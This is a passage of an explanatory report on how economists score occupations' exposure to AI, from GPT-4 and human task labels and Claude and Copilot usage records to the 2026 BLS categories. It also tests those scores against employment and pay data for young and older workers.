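
Eloundou and colleagues had no data on how much time workers spend on each task, so as a rough substitute they gave the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of the others. They noted that barbers had fairly high exposure when every task had equal weight, presumably because minor paperwork then counted as much as cutting hair.

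With *w* set to a half, they estimated that 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half. These became the best-known results. Based on the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed was 3 per cent if E2 tasks were given no weight and 49 per cent if they were given full weight.

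### Where people and GPT-4 disagreed

The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the technology well but not most of the jobs. They mostly rated general activities without seeing the occupation. One such activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, covers both an online merchant who emails confirmations and a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter.

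Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, label every task. Its labels matched the human labels on whether a task was E1 in 80.8 per cent of cases. But people and GPT-4 each put only about 15 per cent of tasks in E1, and two raters who chose that many tasks at random would agree about 75 per cent of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22.

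GPT-4 and the human raters largely agreed on which tasks a language model could speed up, with or without further software (a correlation of 0.65), but agreed much less on which tasks it could speed up by itself. When E2 tasks counted in full, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as completely exposed, while the human raters rated only 15 that way.

### Scores from observed use

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has records of what people use it for. In March 2026 its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a score that uses these records, which they call observed exposure. They calculate it for each task as follows:

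task score = (1 if Claude's records show at least 100 uses at work, otherwise 0) × (1 if the 2023 score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation weight

The automation weight ranges from 0.5 if people use Claude only as a helper to 1 if Claude does the task by itself. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the task scores, weighting each by Claude's estimate of how long the task takes.

In the example above, suppose the records contain 500 uses of Claude for the E1 task, half of them automated, so its weight is 0.75. They also contain 60 uses for the larger E2 task, which is too few to count, and 200 for the smaller one, all with Claude as a helper, so its weight is 0.5. The occupation's score is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Another 1,000 uses for the E0 task, again with Claude as a helper, would leave the score at 0.35, because the filter removes every task rated E0 in the 2023 scores.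 Without the filter, the score would be 0.45.

For now the filter removes little, because only 3 per cent of Claude's use was for tasks rated E0. But it will remove more if AI becomes useful for tasks it could not help with in 2023, and a forecaster would most want to notice those changes.

Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. By the 2023 scores, language models could speed up 94 per cent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude's observed coverage of those occupations was 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 per cent. About 30 per cent of American workers were in occupations with no coverage, such as cooks and bartenders.

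People may still use AI for a task that scores zero. Lawyers may use a specialist legal service, and office staff may use a different company's chatbot. Anthropic reports, for example, that it had seen no use of Claude for authorising prescription refills, a task the 2023 scores rated as fully exposed. Its records do include requests that companies' own software sends to Claude automatically, much of which surveys of workers miss. Anthropic detected growing use for customer service from these requests.

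Microsoft's score comes from conversations with Copilot. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to match about 100,000 American conversations from January to September 2024 with 332 general work activities in O\*NET. They did this separately for what the person wanted and what Copilot did. For example, if someone asks how to mend a leaking tap, the person's goal is to repair the tap and Copilot's action is to explain how. In 40 per cent of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

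An activity counts towards an occupation's score if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of use. Each activity that counts then contributes:

completion rate × share of conversations in which Copilot could help with a moderate or larger part of the activity × the activity's importance to the occupation

Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05 per cent threshold so that as few occupations as possible would have all or none of their activities covered. The scores are therefore useful for comparing occupations, but a single occupation's score means little on its own.

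The conversations also need not be about work. A student's question about history can raise the score of every occupation that involves explaining things to people. This may help explain some odd results, such as an average score of 0.30 for hotel porters and concierges but 0.06 for legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals. Scores based on 2024 conversations also understate what people can now do with AI, because the data predate most AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own.

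### Credit for software that nobody has built

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much the number of exposed workers depends on choices like the value of *w*. They used seven openly available AI models to label all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET. They updated the 2023 instructions so that the imagined chatbot could browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts.

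Mouchel and colleagues also gave the models news reports and research abstracts related to the task, and details of the occupation's working conditions. Each model had to split the task into steps and label it according to the step that takes up most of the time. They then combined the labels into two indexes. One is a simple average of the seven models, and the other gives more weight to the models whose labels best match the recorded use of Claude.

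The seven models rarely gave the labels that depend on further software or on vision. They put between 12 and 24 per cent of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 41 per cent in the 2023 scores. But six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had. The comparison with the 2023 scores therefore depends on *w*. This table gives the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5:

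| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks (*w*) | 2023 scores | Average of seven models | Models weighted to match Claude's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new indices find more exposed workers than the 2023 scores when only direct exposure counts, and fewer when tasks that need additional software count in full. When those tasks count half, as is usual, one index finds slightly more exposed workers than the 2023 scores and the other finds fewer.

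Mouchel and colleagues argue convincingly that no data can settle which value is right. Evidence can show how much of the missing software has been built by a given date, and the new labels partly do that. But how much credit a score should give to software that is still missing, if any, depends on the score's purpose. An employment office planning for next year should give it little, while a 16-year-old choosing a career might reasonably give it a lot.

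The choice of *w* also affects which occupations rank highest. When *w* is at least 0.5, the index weighted to match how Claude is used ranks occupations in nearly the same order as the 2023 scores (rank correlation 0.92). When *w* is zero, the correlation falls to 0.54.

The instructions mattered as well. Without the news, the working conditions and the rule about steps, the simple average put 69 million workers above 0.5, compared with 39 million with them. Mouchel and colleagues added all three together, so their test cannot separate the effect of each. Some occupations also moved a long way from their 2023 scores in the index weighted to match Claude's use:

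| Occupation | 2023 score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The new scores are not necessarily better. Nobody with experience of the jobs checked the labels, and the models that assigned them were much smaller than the leading systems they were judging. Matching scores to Claude's use also tends to lower them, because 92 per cent of the tasks show no recorded use. Nearly a quarter of the tasks that people do use Claude for were rated E0 in that index. Some of these ratings may be right, since people can find AI useful for a task without halving the time it takes.

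### The choice of model

AI models are cheap to use as raters, so most recent scores rely on them. To test how much the choice of model matters, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, gave nine models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. They set a lower threshold than Eloundou and colleagues, a time saving of 25 per cent, and weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was in their job.

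The share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending only on which model rated them. The models' rankings of jobs were much more similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Rerunning one model gave almost the same ranking, but switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings about as much as switching to another company's model. Henseke and colleagues therefore use only a job's rank in their analysis.

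The 2023 method has the same problem. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues repeated the method with three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix desk work with physical work. An estimate of the percentage of jobs exposed to AI therefore means little unless the model, the instructions and the cut-off are given with it.

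Rankings are safer, but the models could all be wrong in the same way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspect that a model's ratings mostly repeat common opinions from the text it learned from. If so, nine models could agree that an occupation is exposed because many people have written that it is. Comparing more models would not reveal such a mistake, but records of how people use AI or tests of AI on the actual work could.

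### How closely the scores agree

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built their exposure index from expert assessments of progress in areas of AI such as image recognition and language modelling. Online workers then judged how closely each area relates to human abilities such as oral expression or a steady hand, and O\*NET supplied the importance of each ability to each occupation. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between this index and a language-model exposure score.

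*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) introduces an index of how far AI can assist workers rather than replace them, and compares it with earlier scores for 207 occupations. These are some of the correlations researchers have reported:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 2023 scores and Mouchel and colleagues' index weighted to match Claude's use | 0.85 |
| 2023 scores and Microsoft's Copilot score | 0.73 |
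| 2023 scores and Anthropic's observed exposure | 0.64 |
| Index of AI assistance and 2023 scores, with E2 counted in full | 0.85 |
| Index of AI assistance and 2023 scores, with E2 counted as zero | 0.21 |

The last two rows compare one index with two versions of the same 2023 labels. A researcher who says a new index "agrees with the 2023 scores" could therefore mean very different things, depending on *w*.

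Some of the agreement also comes from shared inputs. Most of these scores start from the same O\*NET descriptions, and Anthropic's filter uses the 2023 labels directly. Schaal found that an index made with completely different instructions still correlated highly with the 2023 scores, and took this as support for the method. This shows that the wording of the instructions affects rankings less than one might fear. But both indices came from language models reading the same database, so they could share its errors.

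Two indices can be highly correlated and still disagree widely about single occupations. The new index and the 2023 one have a correlation of 0.85, but the new score for court reporters is less than a quarter of the 2023 score. That difference matters a great deal to a court reporter deciding whether to retrain, even though it matters little to an economist comparing hundreds of occupations.

### High-paid work moves up the ranking

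Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues matched several scores to the same list of occupations and measured how each relates to median pay:

| Score | Correlation with pay | Some of its five highest-scoring occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, tax preparers, telemarketers |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | −0.07 | Concierges, mechanical drafters, brokerage clerks |
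| Webb's AI score | 0.27 | Marine engineers, astronomers, physicists |
| ILO, 2023 version | 0.28 | Data entry keyers, typists, billing clerks |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 | Survey researchers, interpreters, writers |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 | Genetic counsellors, actuaries, budget analysts |

The scores for language models reverse Frey and Osborne's ranking, since better-paid occupations now tend to be the most exposed. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters scored writers and authors at 0.83, while Frey and Osborne had scored writers at 0.04. Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks for dishwashers or short-order cooks, the kind of service work that Frey and Osborne had often rated high-risk.

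Much of this reversal arises because Frey and Osborne asked about any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while Eloundou and colleagues asked only about software that handles text, code and images. A dishwasher's job could be at risk from a robot but not from a chatbot. Both methods covered writing software, so their disagreement about writers comes instead from Frey and Osborne's assumption about originality.

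Exposure stops rising before the top of the pay scale. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters gave an average exposure score of 0.06 to occupations that need little preparation, 0.47 to those that usually need a bachelor's degree, and 0.43 to those that need a master's degree or more, such as pharmacists and lawyers.

Tomlinson and colleagues doubt that exposure is strongly linked to pay. The correlation between their Copilot score and pay is only 0.13, and sales and customer service jobs, many of them badly paid, score highly. Their result differs from earlier ones partly because they weighted each occupation by its number of workers, while some earlier studies gave a small occupation like astronomy as much weight as shop work.

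The link between exposure and pay also depends on the data used to adjust a score. Mouchel and colleagues weighted their index to match how people use Claude. On that index, 0.5 per cent of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 4.7 per cent on the 2023 scores. For the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34 to 38 per cent. Claude's users do a lot of well-paid office work, so a score based on their use gives less weight to other people's jobs. A retraining programme that used this index would direct more of its money to the highest-paid workers than one that used the 2023 scores.

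### The exposure categories BLS published in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first used Felten and colleagues' exposure scores to choose occupations for research, and later used the 2023 scores. On 27 August 2026 it released its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) alongside its job projections for 2025–35. The categories rate each occupation's exposure as low, moderate, high or very high.

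According to TechInformed, a technology news site, BLS combined five outside sources. Three estimate theoretical exposure by comparing AI's abilities with those an occupation needs, and two use records of what people do with Claude and Copilot. Combining sources that disagree is sensible because an odd result in one counts for less, but it does not remove errors they share. For example, if BLS used Anthropic's published measure for Claude, tasks that the 2023 scores rated E0 would still count as zero in that measure, even if people now use AI for them.

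The categories are relative. BLS put 206 of the roughly 800 occupations it covers in the top group, which means only that AI can help with or complete more of their tasks than in other occupations. A ranking always has a top group, so the number of occupations in it cannot show whether AI has become more capable from one year to the next.

BLS warns that the categories do not separate tasks AI would take over from tasks it would help with, and that they are not forecasts of employment, wages or worker replacement. For example, customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high exposure group, but BLS expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5 per cent by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs, and web developers to increase by nearly 4 per cent.

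State agencies have begun to plan around the categories. In *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, Nancy Farias, director of the California Employment Development Department, said the department was working to combine such measures with the state's own employment data. This is safer than judging an occupation by its category alone, because the employment data can show where the ranking is wrong.

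## First tests of AI exposure scores against jobs and pay

By late 2026, economists could test the exposure scores against nearly four years of employment figures since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Few data sets record which workers or firms use AI, so most tests use exposure scores as a proxy. Researchers sort occupations by score, usually the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and compare how employment or pay changed in more and less exposed occupations after the release. Many also subtract any gap that was already growing before then, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if employment rises by 4 per cent in exposed occupations and by 10 per cent elsewhere, the gap is −6 percentage points. If the exposed occupations had fallen behind by 2 points over an equally long period before ChatGPT, the estimate is −4 points.

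### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known result comes from payroll records from ADP, which serves firms employing over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that by September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed, while employment of more experienced workers was stable. They compared jobs within the same firm, so a downturn at one company could not produce the result.

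Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 in a revision with the same title. They followed a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees and sorted occupations into fifths by the 2023 scores. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths after November 2022 and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If it had grown equally fast in the exposed occupations, it would have reached 1.10 times its 2022 level instead of 0.89 times, so the shortfall is:

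1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19, or 19 per cent

This figure is not an update of the earlier 16 per cent, because it involves no comparison within firms. The same simpler measure showed a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025, so that gap has widened. The within-firm gap has become less certain. After the researchers improved the way they matched job titles to scores and filled in missing titles, the original method gave a gap of 5.3 log points for the most exposed fifth, down from 11.7 in the first version of the paper, and this could easily be due to chance. The gap for the next most exposed fifth was 12.8 log points, which is slightly larger than before and unlikely to be due to chance.

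Part of the 19 per cent therefore probably comes from differences between firms, though AI may have caused some of those differences. If a call-centre company uses AI to shrink its whole workforce, for example, comparing jobs within the company misses some of the effect.

Experienced workers in the same occupations did much better than those under 26. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses had little effect on the totals. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6 per cent in all occupations.

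Young workers' rate of leaving their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, and the employment gap came from a larger fall in hiring. As with industrial robots in Germany, the people who lost out were mainly those who were never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates.

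Changes in employment also varied with how people use AI. Using Anthropic's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how often people in each occupation delegate tasks to Claude and how often they use it as a helper. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 10 points more where the share of delegation was one standard deviation higher. The share of helper use had no clear link with young workers' employment and a small positive link with that of workers over 40. Interest rates and remote work seem unlikely to produce this pattern, so it is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible. But occupations where people delegate tasks to AI may also differ from others in ways that the researchers did not measure.

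### The same age group in other data

ADP's clients are not a cross-section of American employers. The sample contains too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants, and young people may have found exposed jobs at new or small firms outside it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, therefore used two public sources. One is the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government records of employment by industry and age. The other is the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. Their measure also takes account of how older workers fared:

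gap = (young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other)

In the government records, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 14.3 log points in exposed industries and rose by 8.2 in others. Employment of 35- to 44-year-olds rose by 2.3 log points in exposed industries and, by implication, by about 7.0 in others. Relative to other industries, employment in exposed industries fell by 17.8 log points more for the younger group than for the older group: (−14.3 − 8.2) − (2.3 − 7.0) = −17.8.

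This table compares that result with others for American workers in their early to mid-twenties:

| Data | Comparison | Period | Relative change in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | Most and least exposed fifths | Nov 2022–June 2026 | −18 points |
| ADP payrolls | The same, allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation | Nov 2022–June 2026 | −9 points |
| ADP payrolls | Most and least exposed fifths | 2022–24 | −13 points |
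| American Community Survey | Most and least exposed fifths | 2022–24 | −2 points (could be chance) |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Young and older workers, by industry | 2022–25 | −18 log points |
| Current Population Survey | Young and older workers, national totals | To September 2026 | −13 log points |
| Current Population Survey | The same, with every occupation, state and month counted equally | To September 2026 | −2 log points (could be chance) |

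Every estimate is negative, but they range from large to almost zero. Results from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, differ from ADP's mainly in education, health and public administration. In those sectors, young workers in the most exposed jobs did 7 points worse than those in the least exposed according to ADP, but 25 points better according to the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers explains some of this difference. In professional, information and financial services, both sources show the most exposed young workers doing more than 20 points worse in 2022–24. The evidence of a loss is therefore much stronger for these industries than for the economy as a whole.

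Weighting also explains why the two results from the Current Population Survey differ, and it probably explains part of the conflict between the tests of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The national totals are more useful for estimating how many young people were affected, but a few large occupations can determine them.

There are similar signs in Europe. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reported that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Fewer contracts were ending too, so people already in these jobs were not being pushed out. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reported falling employment among people starting their careers in highly exposed occupations, while total employment was stable.

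Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that the unemployment rate of recent American graduates had not jumped in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, compared with earlier summers. It also had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

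These results can be reconciled with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a junior analyst but took a job as a care assistant is still employed, and young people's employment in less exposed occupations has grown. Such a graduate may still have lost income, and none of these tests measures how much.

### Workers of all ages

Researchers who look at workers of all ages have found much smaller effects. In *AI and Jobs* (Economic Innovation Group, 2025), Eckhardt and Goldschlag sorted American workers by Felten and colleagues' index and followed their unemployment rates. Between 2022 and early 2025 the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points for the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were also no more likely than before to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations.

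Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the test with four other measures of exposure. Two of the five measures, both based on tasks labelled by language models, showed a relative rise in unemployment for the most exposed workers, of about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. The comparison could hide an effect of AI. The least exposed occupations include many construction jobs, and the most exposed workers are better paid, better educated and usually less likely to be unemployed. When hiring slows for ordinary reasons, unemployment tends to rise most among manual workers, which could offset job losses among office workers in the comparison.

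Australia's employment department (DEWR) reached a slightly more negative result. Its *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) used scores that a government agency had built with the ILO's earlier method. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6 per cent between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. The department then modelled quarterly figures for 355 occupations going back to 2015, allowing for each occupation's earlier trend. It estimated that an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average had about 2 per cent fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had.

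DEWR warned against reading this as proof that AI had destroyed jobs. The estimate was no longer statistically significant when DEWR used two other exposure measures, or when it left the pandemic out of the earlier trend. Many of the most exposed occupations, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators, had been declining for years. Employment of software and applications programmers, also in the most exposed fifth, had grown by 25 per cent. Employment of Australians aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than that of people aged 25 and over.

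In both these tests and the ADP data, exposed occupations as a whole had not lost a large share of their jobs by the first half of 2026. Whether the results show a small effect often depends on which exposure score is used. The choice of score matters much less for young Americans. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced the 2023 scores with five alternatives, including one from before language models, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 per cent with every one. Moving a few occupations between groups can eliminate a 2 per cent effect, but usually not a gap of nearly 20 per cent.

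### Pay and actual use of AI

Researchers in Denmark can link workers' survey answers about AI to their tax records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They then compared the monthly earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

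Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for this, the difference was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent in either direction. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

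Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since 2022, and the earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that chatbots raised their earnings, because people often change occupation for better pay.

Everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so the comparison of users and non-users leaves out anyone who had already lost such a job and not found another. To cover these people, Humlum and Vestergaard also compared whole workplaces, using records of everyone who worked there, including people who had since left. They found that early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces, and those that encouraged it did not change how many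 people they hired or lost.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early losses, because it uses a record of who adopted the technology instead of an exposure score. But it could miss managers who stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, which they can do whether or not they encourage chatbots today. The data also stop in December 2024, before most AI agents.

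American evidence on adopting firms points the other way. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger studied résumés and job advertisements and found that firms adopting generative AI had reduced junior employment, mainly by hiring more slowly (cited in Lambert and Schindler, 2026, *The Broken Ladder*). They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate AI into its work. Such a firm is probably changing more than one that tells its accountants they may use a chatbot, so the results may differ partly because some firms have gone further in adopting AI. Firms that advertise for AI staff may also differ in other ways, for example by being in technology industries that had hired too many people in 2021.

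Other tests of pay also found little sign of losses. ADP's records show hardly any link between exposure and base pay at any age, although base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. Lambert and Schindler cite one exception, a study by Azar and colleagues, which estimated that average wages at exposed firms fell by 4.5 per cent and starting pay for junior positions by 6.3 per cent.

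### Other changes that hit the same jobs

A score can appear to predict AI's effects when something else is hurting the same occupations. The pandemic, higher interest rates and remote work all changed office jobs around the time generative AI arrived.

Lambert and Schindler make the most detailed case for remote work. They argue that it raises the cost of supervising and training beginners, which gives employers a reason to hire experienced people. Remote work and AI also suit many of the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both, electricians and janitors near the bottom, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. A test that includes only AI exposure therefore also picks up part of any effect of remote work. If both scores are in standard deviations, then:

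estimated effect of AI = true effect of AI + correlation × effect of remote work

Suppose AI has no effect, but a one-standard-deviation increase in remote work lowers the junior share of new hires by 2.5 percentage points. Because AI exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.77, a test of AI exposure alone would still show a fall of 0.77 × 2.5 = 1.9 points.

To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used résumé records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure and remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicted that the junior share of new hires would be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish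 from zero. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 also went on to hire relatively fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same test to the ADP data and got the opposite result. By 2025, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure lowered the junior share of hires by 1.06 points on its own and by 1.52 points once they included remote work, while remote work's own effect became slightly positive. The studies differ mainly in their data. Lambert and Schindler identified junior workers from a classification of positions and work histories, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age, so only the first method would count a 35-year-old who retrains and takes a starter job as junior. The scores for AI exposure and remote work are so closely related that fairly small differences like this can shift an effect from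 one to the other.

Neither study can settle the matter on its own. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence in their graduate data that unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations that were easier to do remotely, which slightly favours remote work as the explanation. Remote work and AI may also act together, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

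Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms often hire less when borrowing costs more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly employment in each occupation had reacted to past rate changes. This changed the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries such as construction, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

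The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains part of the decline. Among young workers in the ADP data, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, and almost all of that reversal had happened by November 2022. The other 17 or so points left the most exposed occupations below their 2018–19 position relative to the least exposed.

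Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. In the ADP data, comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap. The smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect if the pandemic damaged students' education or employers wanted fewer graduates for some other reason. But if AI is good at exactly what people learn at university, the adjustment removes some of AI's effect. There are also few similar occupations to compare, because college graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

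Meng and Chen raised a broader doubt by repeating their test on earlier recessions and their aftermath. The gap was −16.8 log points for the 2001 recession and −19.3 for that of 2008–09, close to the recent −17.8, even though language models were not yet in use. Young people in these jobs seem to lose out whenever employers become cautious. In the earlier recessions, employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups, but this time it appears to have held steady or risen slightly for older workers. Either AI or remote work could have raised demand for experienced staff.

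### How a test could miss real losses

A score published in 2023 could have ranked occupations correctly and still shown no effect in 2024 data, because few firms had adopted AI. When Eckhardt and Goldschlag ran their tests, only about 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. In Australia, DEWR found the negative link clearer in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT's release, although the estimates fluctuated a lot.

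Unemployment figures by occupation can also miss the people most likely to lose out. Statisticians classify the unemployed by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job is not counted under any occupation.

Losses can also fall on workers in occupations with low scores. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give the example of a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. If AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, that worker would be classified as exposed, but the firm might give them some of the less skilled workers' tasks and dismiss one of those workers instead.

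Comparing occupations within a firm can miss the effect of AI if the firm cuts back in all of them. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) scores whole firms by their exposure to AI agents and compares how their job advertisements changed over six months. More exposed firms advertised fewer jobs in all five broad occupational groups, so a comparison of occupations within these firms would have found little difference. But the firms may instead have cut back because they were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI.

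Most tests give an occupation the same score in 2023 and 2026, although AI can now do far more. Dominski and Lee let their scores change as AI improved and compared them with data from the Current Population Survey. According to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, they found that increases in exposure were associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Scores that change over time can pick up effects that fixed scores miss, but they rise over the same years in which interest rates and remote work were also changing the labour market, which makes AI's effect harder to isolate.

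Combining several scores may help more than choosing the best one. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested exposure scores against state unemployment insurance records for 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted which occupations had higher unemployment or more people leaving their jobs, but a combination of scores did substantially better. Each score may capture a different part of what makes a job vulnerable. The records end before ChatGPT's release, so the combination still has to be tested on the years since employers began using generative AI.

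## Adapting the estimates to general-purpose AI

Most current methods assume that a technology changes one part of the economy and leaves the rest alone. Driverless trucks would affect drivers and truck stops, but a displaced driver could still look for work in an industry the trucks didn't affect. General-purpose AI reaches most occupations at once, as the 2023 exposure scores suggested. A clerk, a paralegal and a translator could all lose work in the same year and apply for the same jobs. Economists also have few unaffected occupations to compare them with.

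The scores also go out of date quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the theoretical sources for its August 2026 exposure categories are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. The two records of actual use come mostly from 2024 and 2025.

The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of how much AI can change in 13 months. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients paid to do them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported a rate of 2.5 per cent for the best agent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. The index covers only work that freelancers can do remotely, and clients may not give a project to AI even if it could do the work. Still, anyone who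 rated freelancers as safe in October 2025 because agents nearly always failed would have had to reconsider by November 2026. Estimates that give credit for software nobody has built yet do not solve this problem, because they allow for new tools around an existing model but not for a much better model.

Economists have proposed several changes to the estimates. Most of them add something that exposure scores leave out.

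### Adding demand

Leontief and Duchin's forecast for clerks was less accurate because they held demand fixed, and an exposure score ignores demand. To account for demand, a forecaster needs to know how much of an industry's cost is labour, how much firms lower prices when their costs fall, and how customers respond.

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 30 per cent, labour is 60 per cent of the cost, and firms pass on the whole saving. The price then falls by 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 per cent. If the demand elasticity is the same at every price, then:

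new employment ÷ old employment = 0.7 × 0.82^(−elasticity)

Employment falls by 23 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises by 4 per cent if it is 2. It stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.8.

The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the simpler rule that employment rises if the elasticity is above 1. That is true only if labour is the only cost and firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If the firms in the example kept half the saving as profit, the price would fall by 9 per cent, and employment would fall by 15 per cent even with an elasticity of 2.

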